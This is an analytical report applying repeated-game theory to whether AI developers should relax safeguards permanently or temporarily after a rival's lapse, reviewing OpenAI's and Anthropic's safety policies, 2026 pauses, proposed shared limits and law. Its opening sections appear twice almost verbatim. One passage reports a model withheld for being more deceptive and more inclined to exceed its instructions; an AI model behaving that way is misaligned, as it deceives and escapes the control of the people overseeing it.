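# Permanent versus time-limited relaxation of AI safeguards after a rival's lapse

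## Two ways to answer a rival's lapse

A safeguard-matching commitment is a promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to keep certain safeguards as long as its rivals keep comparable ones. These safeguards make serious harm from a powerful model less likely. They include security against theft of the model, filters that stop it from helping with weapons, and a delay of release until tests are complete. They take time and money. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and the model earns nothing until it is deployed. A developer that keeps such safeguards may fall behind a rival that does not. It may therefore want the option to relax them, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes that option in case a rival releases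 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Suppose two developers, A and B, lead the field. Each has a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and each is holding its model back until its filters and security are good enough, which costs it several months of sales. Each has announced that it will keep doing this as long as the other does. Then B releases its model with neither the filters nor the security. This is a lapse, meaning the release or development of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A now has a reason to lower its own safeguards in response (relaxation). Its announcement allowed for this but didn't specify how long the relaxation would last.

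A could follow the strategy game theorists call grim trigger, keeping the matched safeguards until the first lapse and then relaxing them permanently. Or A could relax them for a fixed number of periods, L, called the punishment phase, and then return them to their earlier level, which is called reinstatement. Slantchev (2004), in *Repeated Games*, calls a strategy of this kind "Limited Retaliation" and stipulates that cooperation resumes whatever happened during the phase, so the return is automatic after L periods. Under tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, the length of the response depends instead on what the rival does in the meantime.

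### The game between the developers

A small model captures the problem. In each period A and B choose, at the same time, whether to keep their safeguards or relax them, and what each earns depends on both choices. Write c for a developer's payoff when both keep safeguards, t when it alone relaxes, p when both relax, and s when it alone keeps them. The model assumes that t > c > p > s. It is best to be the only one without the burden and worst to be the only one with it, and both developers would rather have joint safeguards than joint relaxation. With c = 3, t = 5, p = 1 and s = 0, the game for one period (the stage game) looks like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

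| | B keeps safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A relaxes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same four numbers. The payoffs also meet a condition that writers on the repeated game often add, that c be at least the average of t and s (here c is 3 and the average is 2.5). If c were lower than that average, the two developers could do better by taking turns to lapse than by both keeping their safeguards.

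The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured what a real developer would earn in any of the four cells, and even the ordering is an assumption. A developer whose customers pay for safety might earn more by being the only one to keep its safeguards than by joining a general relaxation, which would make this a different game. The payoffs also cover only developers' earnings, so harm to everyone else counts only if it reduces those earnings through lawsuits, regulation or lost trust. Earlier models of AI races also use assumed payoffs. For example, the 2020 paper *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* has two teams share a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed of development.

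## Two ways to answer a rival's lapse

A safeguard-matching commitment is a promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to keep certain safeguards as long as its rivals keep comparable ones. These safeguards make serious harm from a powerful model less likely. They include security against theft of the model, filters that stop it from helping with weapons, and delaying release until tests are complete. They take time and money. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and it earns nothing from the model until then. A developer that maintains such safeguards alone may lose ground to one that does not. It may therefore want the option to relax its safeguards, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes this option for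 cases where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Suppose two developers, A and B, lead the field. Each has a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and each is holding its model back until its filters and security are good enough, losing several months of sales. Each has announced that it will keep holding back as long as the other does. Then B releases its model without the filters or the security. This is a lapse, meaning the release or development of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A now has a reason to respond by lowering its own safeguards, which this report calls relaxation, and its announcement allows this. But A never said how long the relaxation would last.

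A could keep the matched safeguards until the rival's first lapse and then abandon them permanently, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. Or A could relax its safeguards for a fixed number of periods, L (the punishment phase), and then return them to their earlier level (reinstatement). Slantchev (2004), in *Repeated Games*, calls a strategy of this kind "Limited Retaliation" and stipulates that cooperation resumes whatever happened during the punishment phase. Reinstatement is automatic in the sense that it depends only on how many periods have passed. Under tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move, the length of the response depends instead on what the rival does in the meantime.

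### The game between the developers

A small model captures the problem. In each period A and B choose, at the same time, whether to keep their safeguards or relax them, and what each earns depends on both choices. Write c for a developer's payoff when both keep safeguards, t when it alone relaxes, p when both relax, and s when it alone keeps them. The model assumes that t > c > p > s. It is best to be the only one without the burden and worst to be the only one with it, and both developers would rather have joint safeguards than joint relaxation. With c = 3, t = 5, p = 1 and s = 0, the game for one period (the stage game) looks like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

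| | B keeps safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A relaxes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same four numbers to teach it. The payoffs also satisfy a condition that some writers add to the definition, that c be at least the average of t and s. Here c is 3 and the average is 2.5. If c were below the average, the two developers could do better by taking turns to lapse than by both keeping their safeguards.

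The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured what a real developer would earn in any of the four cells, and even the ordering is an assumption. A developer whose customers pay for safety might earn more by keeping its safeguards when its rival relaxes than by relaxing too, which would make this a different game. The payoffs cover only the developers' earnings, so they include harm to others only to the extent that it reduces those earnings through lawsuits, regulation or lost trust. Earlier models of AI races also rest on assumed payoffs. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two teams share a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed of development.

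A player's best reply is the choice that earns it the most, given what the other player does. If A and B play only once and B keeps its safeguards, A earns 5 by relaxing its own and 3 by keeping them. If B relaxes, A earns 1 by relaxing and 0 by keeping. Relaxing is therefore A's best reply in either case, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best reply to the others. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, both developers relax and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both kept their safeguards. A promise to keep safeguards doesn't change this if nobody enforces it, because each developer would still earn more by breaking its promise.

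Playing the game a known number of times does not help either. In the last period, neither side can respond later to a lapse, so both relax. Both can foresee this, so restraint in the period before gains them nothing, and they relax then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. But it requires each side to be very certain of how the other reasons, and real people mostly do not follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length until the last few rounds.

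### What repetition changes

If neither developer knows which period will be the last, the backward argument cannot start, and each developer has to weigh a gain now against losses later. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away is weighted by δ², and so on. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that the race will end before the next period. A developer that weighs next year's earnings at 95 per cent of this year's, and sees a 95 per cent chance that the race will still be on, has a δ of about 0.9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash recognised in the early 1950s that impatience and the chance of the race ending have the same effect, in a brief comment on an early prisoner's dilemma experiment. In the same comment, he described grim trigger and noted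 that it was an equilibrium.

At that δ, a developer that earns 3 in every period has a stream worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) = 30. Now let B consider a lapse. Its total, and A's, depend on what follows:

| Course of events (δ = 0.9) | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| No lapse | 30 | 30 |
| B lapses once, and A does not respond | 32 | 27 |
| B lapses, both relax for three periods, then both reinstate | 27.1 | 22.1 |
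| B lapses, and both relax for ever | 14 | 9 |

With a three-period phase, B earns 5 in the period of the lapse, then 1 in each of the next three periods (worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.4), then 3 in every period after that (worth 0.9⁴ × 30, or about 19.7). A earns 0 in the period of the lapse and the same as B in every later period.

If A does not respond to the lapse, B gains 2 overall and has no reason not to lapse again. Three periods of joint relaxation turn that gain into a loss of about 3, and permanent relaxation turns it into a loss of 16. If B cares this much about the future, it would therefore keep its safeguards under either threat. The permanent threat also deters much less patient rivals, down to a δ of one half with these payoffs, while any finite phase of relaxation requires a more patient rival.

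These calculations assume that A and B would carry out the threat, which Nash equilibrium does not guarantee. Two strategies can be best replies to each other as long as nobody lapses, yet include a threat that a player would abandon after a lapse. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring that no player can gain by departing from its strategy after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. To verify this, it is enough to check that no player gains by departing once, at any point, and then following its strategy again.

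A small change in the wording of grim trigger can make it fail the test. Suppose each developer plans to relax permanently once the *other* has lapsed, but its own lapses change nothing. After B lapses, A relaxes. Because A had kept its safeguards until then, B's plan requires B to restore its own for one period, earning 0, before relaxing again. B would do better to relax at once and earn 1. Slantchev calls this version naive and shows that it fails the test; the lecture notes *Repeated games* (2015) make the same objection. In the corrected version, both developers relax permanently after a lapse by either. Relaxing is then each one's best reply to the other (earning 1 rather than 0), and the strategy is subgame-perfect if δ is at least one half. Relaxing is also the best reply during a fixed phase, since a developer that restored its safeguards early would earn 0 instead of 1 without shortening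 the phase. In both responses, then, the developer that lapsed stays relaxed along with the one it injured.

Repetition makes joint safeguards possible but not certain. Both developers relaxing in every period is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any δ, and Slantchev finds it troubling that game theory has no mechanism for choosing between equilibria. In the AI race model in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments*, developers that played tit-for-tat, starting safely and then copying their rival's previous move, did not make the outcome safer, contrary to the usual finding for repeated dilemmas. Because the model tests only that conditional strategy and tracks how strategies fare in a population rather than what two far-sighted rivals would choose, it does not settle whether a response should be permanent or time-limited. It does count against assuming that a safeguard must deter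 lapses simply because it is conditional.

### Punishment and its price

"Punishment" is a technical term here, which Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II*, puts in quotation marks. It means a course of play that leaves a player worse off after a lapse than it would have been without one. A may relax its safeguards with no wish to hurt B, either because being the only careful developer would put it at too great a disadvantage or because it judges that its own safeguards now achieve little. OpenAI words its clause as a response to a changed risk landscape. A's motive doesn't change the sums in the table, but the relaxation can deter B only if B expects it before deciding whether to lapse and would lose by it. If A keeps its plans secret, B won't take the relaxation into account, however long it lasts. And if B sells in a different market and is barely affected by whether A has safeguards,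 even a well-publicized threat won't change B's choice.

Relaxation also differs from a fine or a sanction. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers that agree to play safe, on terms that bind only if all of them accept, and that face a penalty if they break the agreement. Either the partner that kept the agreement or an outside body such as the European Union imposes the penalty, and a partner that does so reduces its own earnings. A developer that relaxes after a lapse has no such loss at the outset. If it expects B to stay relaxed, relaxing raises its earnings from 0 to 1. Starting the relaxed phase therefore takes little resolve, and any difficulty lies in ending it.

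How much a phase deters depends on the payoffs as well as its length. Magazinnik's *Repeated Games* gives a trade example in which two economies earn 10 each under free trade, a lone protectionist earns 12, and both earn 4 in a trade war. A country that cheats gains 2 once and loses 6 in every period of the war. In the running example, B also gains 2 once but loses only 2 in every period of the phase, so a phase of the same length deters B much less. Developers' real payoffs could resemble either case.

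Permanent relaxation, or grim trigger, deters a lapse more strongly than a three-period phase, since B loses 16 under the first and about 3 under the second. But it also does more harm once a lapse has happened. A would have had 27 if both developers had gone straight back to their safeguards. Three periods of joint relaxation reduce that by about 5, and permanent relaxation reduces it by 18. The public lives with two unsafe developers for as long as the relaxation lasts. With the three-period phase, both developers return to a payoff of 3 from the fourth period after the lapse, provided that they reinstate their safeguards. Under grim trigger they never do, although Magazinnik points out that both would clearly have an incentive to negotiate a return.

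The last two considerations matter only because A may mistake a harmless release for a lapse, or B may misjudge what A will do. Without such errors, a threat that always worked would never have to be carried out, so it could be any length without doing harm. Magazinnik likewise notes that a finite punishment phase makes cooperation harder to sustain than grim trigger does, but may still be the better choice if players make mistakes.

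## What developers' commitments say about duration and return

Developers describe in published safety policies how they might respond to a rival's lapse. Comparing such a policy with grim trigger or a fixed punishment phase requires knowing what triggers relaxation, how far it may go, how long it may last, and what brings the safeguards back. OpenAI's clause covers only the first two.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

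Section 4.3 of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. In biology, a model has High capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and Critical capability if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the lapse before it responds. The section does not define this standard, but a rumour about a rival's release would presumably not meet it.

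OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires in the same capability area, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not justify weaker filters on biology. It may do so only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

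The last condition rules out matching the rival's safeguards. In the running example A can only keep its safeguards or relax them, but a developer that followed OpenAI's clause would relax them only partway, keeping them stronger than B's. B would probably keep part of its advantage and lose less than the example suggests. The response is also optional, and B gains 2 in the example if A does nothing. A rival that reads the clause therefore cannot tell whether it would gain from a lapse.

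Section 4.3 contains no time limit, review date or rule for reinstatement, but its wording supports two arguments for a return. First, OpenAI is allowed to relax its safeguards because the rival lacks comparable ones, so the reason disappears once the rival has them. Second, if OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival throughout the adjustment, it would have to restore its own safeguards once the rival had fully restored its safeguards. On this reading, the clause is more like tit-for-tat than a fixed phase. But OpenAI draws neither conclusion, and both depend on the rival moving first. If the rival is waiting for OpenAI to do so, both companies could keep their safeguards relaxed forever.

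Some lapses would also give OpenAI a lasting reason to keep its safeguards relaxed. If B publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model, it can add filters to its own service later but cannot recall the copies. The risk from B's release would remain, and OpenAI could argue that stronger safeguards of its own would still achieve little.

Other parts of the framework make it easy for a lower standard to persist. OpenAI describes a deployment's safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which is assessed by the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders. The framework covers new or updated deployments whose risks an existing report does not address, and OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next. OpenAI promises to reassess its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are not working as expected, but a rival's return to good practice is not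 evidence of that kind. A model that OpenAI had approved under a relaxed standard could therefore stay on sale under that standard until somebody chose to reopen the question. The Safety Advisory Group would then make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership would decide, overseen by a board committee.

OpenAI can also take a rival's lapse into account less visibly, under section 4.2. When the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, including any public evidence of their safeguards. A careless release by B could raise that baseline and so affect what the group accepts as sufficient for OpenAI's next model. The conditions of section 4.3 don't apply to this judgement, so OpenAI need not rigorously confirm or publicly acknowledge that a rival's conduct made the difference. But the group judges safeguards afresh for each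 new deployment that needs it, so an improvement by B would count the next time. Section 4.3 has no comparable regular review.

The clause may not survive in this form. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra, a model it had not yet released, came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The changes listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* include stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development, but none concerns rivals. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level under the existing framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version, in which OpenAI had called the framework a living document. OpenAI can therefore add a time limit to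 the clause or delete it, even after a rival has lapsed.

### Anthropic's lead and its offer to rivals

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made its restraint depend on competitors in a different way. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

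This condition concerns a rival's position in the race, whereas OpenAI's concerns a rival's conduct. A competitor that catches up would free Anthropic from pausing even if it kept every safeguard. The condition therefore gives B no particular reason to keep its safeguards, since keeping them would not prevent the response. The condition may still be sensible for Anthropic, because a developer that pauses while an equally capable rival continues may achieve little for safety and lose its influence over the field.

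The condition could also end a pause early. A developer that pauses while others continue uses up its lead, and once the lead is no longer significant, the reason to pause is gone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He also says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. If "significant" means more than that, the condition for pausing will seldom hold.

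In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if others did. Tech Trenches, a personal newsletter critical of the company, says the offer applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. Such a condition is hard to meet. If five rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. This may be too pessimistic, because a rival has more reason to agree when its refusal would wreck the whole arrangement. But the offer sets terms for starting restraint, and a developer that makes it can keep racing until all the others accept. In the running example, A and B could both make this offer and go on earning 1 while each waits for the other.

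### Pauses that end on a date

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and announced measures that Anthropic was taking regardless of what its rivals did. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WSOC-TV, the purpose was to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued inside the company.

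The second measure is a trial of a waiting rule. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. The wait gives human researchers time to study the new model before it helps build its successor. In the meantime, Anthropic may use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability.

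OpenAI had already stopped some of its own work that year. In August it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks, and Free Press Journal reports that many Astra-related and cyber-related research projects would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to reach the standard, as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* records. These restraints end in different ways:

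| Restraint | Shortest length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days | The period runs out |
| The wait that Amodei wants the law to require | About 60 to 90 days | The period runs out, unless an agency extends it |
| OpenAI's pause of Astra-related and cyber-related research | None stated | The work meets a tougher security standard |

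Several of these commitments set a fixed period of restraint. When the 14 days are over, Anthropic may use its new model to build the next one without anyone having to make a further decision. The finite punishment phases that game theorists study instead set a fixed period of relaxation, after which the safeguards return automatically. A developer that announces a six-week delay has therefore made no commitment about how long it would relax its safeguards after a rival's lapse.

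Outsiders also cannot easily check such pauses, and a rival cannot match restraint it cannot observe. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It concedes that something was probably moved. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the filing for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Evaluators working inside the company could in principle confirm the dates for outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that neither has given them the full access of an employee.

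It is also unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV, but Tech Trenches notes that a company that compiles stock indexes was adding the shares to them at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The rise is therefore poor evidence of whether investors saw the six-week delay as much of a loss, and of whether a developer that keeps its safeguards alone earns as little as the model assumes.

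### Shared limits without a penalty

That month, OpenAI itself proposed limits that all developers would share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that developers promise not to cross certain capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Developers would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a starting date.

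Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. The essay also explains why OpenAI wants a common standard. The company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a developer that slows down alone cannot know whether others are doing the same.

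The proposal has no equivalent of section 4.3. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, Altman and Brockman do not specify who would check that developers respect the limits or what would happen if one of them did not. Checking would be difficult because, as Pachocki acknowledges, perplexity is hard to compare between developers, and because OpenAI calculates its own figures with internal code that outsiders cannot inspect. If B crossed a shared limit, A would have to decide for itself whether the agreement still bound it and, if not, how long it could ignore the limit.

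Existing agreements don't settle this either. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but President Trump called it "morally binding" and no court can enforce it, according to Mint. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. With agreed procedures, such a body might eventually supply the missing rules.

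The same post contains a suggestion that comes closer to the theory than anything the companies have published. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade first or another developer caught up. This proposal has an end date and a condition about rivals. But the date is again when restraint ends, and if OpenAI released its upgrade early, Anthropic would be permanently released from the restraint. For the few months it covered, the arrangement would have worked like grim trigger, except that OpenAI could have set it off by releasing a safe model.

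### What an open-ended clause leaves a rival to guess

OpenAI's section 4.3 allows the company to relax its safeguards and later restore them, relax them permanently, or do nothing, so it commits OpenAI to neither grim trigger nor a finite phase. Anthropic's condition about its lead is looser still, because it does not depend on a rival's lapse as such. Neither the 2026 pauses nor the proposed shared limits include a finite phase of relaxation after which safeguards return automatically.

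Developers have a reasonable case for leaving the duration open, because they don't know in advance how dangerous a rival's release will be or how soon the rival will correct it. An end date chosen beforehand could be badly wrong. OpenAI's requirement that relaxation not meaningfully increase overall risk also suggests that the clause is mainly meant to avoid pointless sacrifice, not to punish anyone.

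An open-ended clause is a weak deterrent, though, because a rival that expects a quick return to the old standard, or no response at all, has little to fear. Once OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards, someone at the company must propose returning to the more expensive standard while competitors are still trying to win its customers. If nobody does, the relaxation becomes permanent. The public could then suffer the harm of grim trigger even though the rival never faced a clear threat of it. Stating a duration before any lapse would remove much of this uncertainty, provided that the relaxation was long enough to make a lapse unprofitable.

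### How far the law limits relaxation

Some of these policies now have legal counterparts. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with both.

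A duty to follow a framework does not stop a developer from relaxing its safeguards if the framework permits it. If A's legal document contained a clause like section 4.3, A could use the clause and still be following the document, as long as it met the conditions. If the document contained no such clause, A could amend it and publish its reasons. The California duty therefore makes it harder for A to relax its safeguards without rivals and the public knowing. But it sets no limit on how long the relaxation may last, so A could meet the duty by publishing either a permanent or a temporary change.

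Whether a developer can relax a safeguard without breaching a legal duty also depends on which document contains the promise. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, while its governance framework applies the relevant parts to specific obligations. Anthropic likewise wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real". A developer could then weaken a safeguard promised only in its voluntary policy without breaching its duty to follow the legal one.

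Amodei's proposals would limit relaxation more directly. As Mynavi News explains, an authority could block the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain capability level without meeting the matching safety and security standards. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could require more in most areas. Compliance would not protect a company from liability, so a developer that relaxed its safeguards after a rival's lapse could still have to pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz supports much of this but suspects that a determined developer could game the required risk reports without much difficulty. If the authority enforced its standards, it would deal with B's lapse, and A could relax only safeguards that exceeded the legal minimum, whether for three periods or permanently.

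## How permanent abandonment deters

To deter lapses as strongly as possible, a developer could announce that it will permanently abandon its commitment after a single lapse by B. Whether this works depends on how B weighs one period of extra earnings against everything it would lose afterwards.

### How patient the rival must be

Suppose both developers play grim trigger, in the version where a lapse by either one makes both relax for ever. If B keeps its safeguards, it earns c in every period, which is worth c/(1 − δ) in total. If B lapses, it earns t once and p in every later period, which is worth t + δp/(1 − δ). The threat deters B if

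c/(1 − δ) ≥ t + δp/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c ≥ (1 − δ)t + δp, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (t − c)/(t − p).

In the running example, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. At exactly that value, B is indifferent between keeping its safeguards and lapsing, because both are worth 6. B also gains nothing by waiting to lapse, because until someone lapses it faces the same choice, with the same future payoffs, in every period.

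Put another way, B gains t − c once and loses c − p in every later period. Both differences are 2 in the example, so the threat works once all the later periods together matter to B as much as the present one. Other payoffs move the threshold a long way:

| Case | t | c | p | Lowest δ at which the threat deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A lapse pays far more | 21 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
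| Joint relaxation costs B little | 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| Joint relaxation costs B nothing | 5 | 3 | 3 | None below 1 |

The threshold of one half assumes that A responds in the very next period. It seems low, since a developer that didn't discount the future at all would meet it if it saw at least an even chance, after each period, that the race would go on. But if A needs k periods to discover and confirm the lapse, B earns t in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (t − c)/(t − p). With a δ of 0.9, B is still deterred if A takes six periods (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but not if A takes seven (about 0.48). OpenAI's promise to "rigorously confirm" a lapse before responding therefore weakens deterrence, even if the response would be permanent.

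A would also be willing to carry out the threat. Once both developers have relaxed, restoring safeguards alone lowers a developer's payoff by p − s in that period and brings no later gain, at any δ, because the other stays relaxed regardless. Grim trigger is therefore subgame-perfect whenever δ is at least one half. Both developers could still gain by restoring safeguards together, and Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that a threat may be implausible when players can renegotiate after a defection.

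### What the folk theorems prove

The same reasoning applies well beyond this game. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, considered players who respond to any departure from an agreed pattern of play by returning permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game. If the pattern gives every player more on average than that equilibrium does, sufficiently patient players can sustain it. Friedman claimed only that the result was a Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that his strategies are also subgame-perfect.

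For A and B, the stage-game equilibrium is joint relaxation, which gives each a payoff of 1. Friedman's theorem therefore covers joint safeguards, which give each 3, but it also covers much less attractive arrangements. If A always keeps its safeguards while B keeps its own in only two of every five periods, A averages 1.2 per period and B averages 4.2. Both averages exceed 1, so the threat of permanent relaxation can sustain this arrangement too, and a δ of 0.95 is high enough. A tolerates B's regular releases of unsafe models because permanent relaxation would be slightly worse for A.

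Fudenberg and Maskin asked how far below its stage-game equilibrium payoff a punishment could push a player. The limit is the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which rivals can hold a player who makes its best reply. B's best reply earns 5 if A keeps its safeguards and 1 if A relaxes them, so A can hold B down to 1 but no lower. Their theorem states that, in a two-player game, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minmax payoff can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

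In the prisoner's dilemma this adds nothing to Friedman's result, because the stage-game equilibrium already gives everyone the minmax payoff, as Manea notes in the lecture slides *Repeated games*. In other games a player may have to hurt itself to hold a rival down to that level, and it might not keep doing so forever. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players therefore uses a temporary punishment. After a deviation, each player holds the other down for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the original pattern. If either refuses to take part, the punishment starts again.

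An earlier approach, for players who don't discount the future, punished those who failed to punish, for longer and longer if necessary. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can fail when players do discount, because distant periods matter so little to them that lengthening a punishment eventually adds almost nothing to its severity. This also limits how much permanence can strengthen a threat of relaxation, since it adds only later periods, which B cares about least.

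With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players always receive identical payoffs. The minmax payoff is 0, but every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average of at least a quarter, because anyone who punishes another player suffers just as much. They rule out such cases by requiring "full dimensionality", meaning that the set of possible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The players can then punish a deviator for a while and afterwards reward the punishers with slightly higher payoffs. Abreu, Dutta and Smith later weakened the condition, according to Manea, to require only that no two players have equivalent payoff functions.

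Competing AI developers would probably meet the weaker condition, since one company's gain in market share is often another's loss. Grim trigger doesn't need this condition, because Friedman's theorem holds for any number of players. But if one of five developers lapses and the other four permanently relax their safeguards, the four that kept their promise are harmed along with the one that broke it. Fudenberg and Maskin's construction treats the deviator differently from the rest. That is hard to do with safeguards, because a developer that relaxes them competes harder against everyone.

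The folk theorems establish that patient players can sustain many different equilibrium outcomes in an infinitely repeated game (Rasmusen, 1992), but they don't predict which one will occur. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, observes that economists sometimes assume that players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. The theorems also cover only what happens as δ approaches 1, and a developer that expects the race to be over in two years may have a δ well below 1.

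They also don't rank punishments. To prove that an outcome is possible, a theorist needs only one threat that works and has no reason to look for the least harmful one.

### The case for a permanent response

Grim trigger is simple because A only has to remember whether anyone has ever lapsed, and neither developer has to count periods or settle who restores its safeguards first. According to *Test-then-Punish* (2026), grim trigger is a standard way to prove the folk theorem when players observe each other's actions perfectly. A also doesn't have to know exactly how patient B is, because the same strategy is an equilibrium at every δ above one half. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) examines this kind of robustness and confirms that Friedman's equilibria have it. But a long enough fixed phase of joint relaxation has it too, so this is not much of a reason to prefer permanence.

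The size of the threat is a better reason. B can always earn at least 1 per period by relaxing, so no equilibrium in this game can leave B with less than grim trigger does. Therefore, if δ is below one half, no threat made up of keeping and relaxing safeguards can sustain joint safeguards in every period. Punishing B more harshly would require some other way to hurt it.

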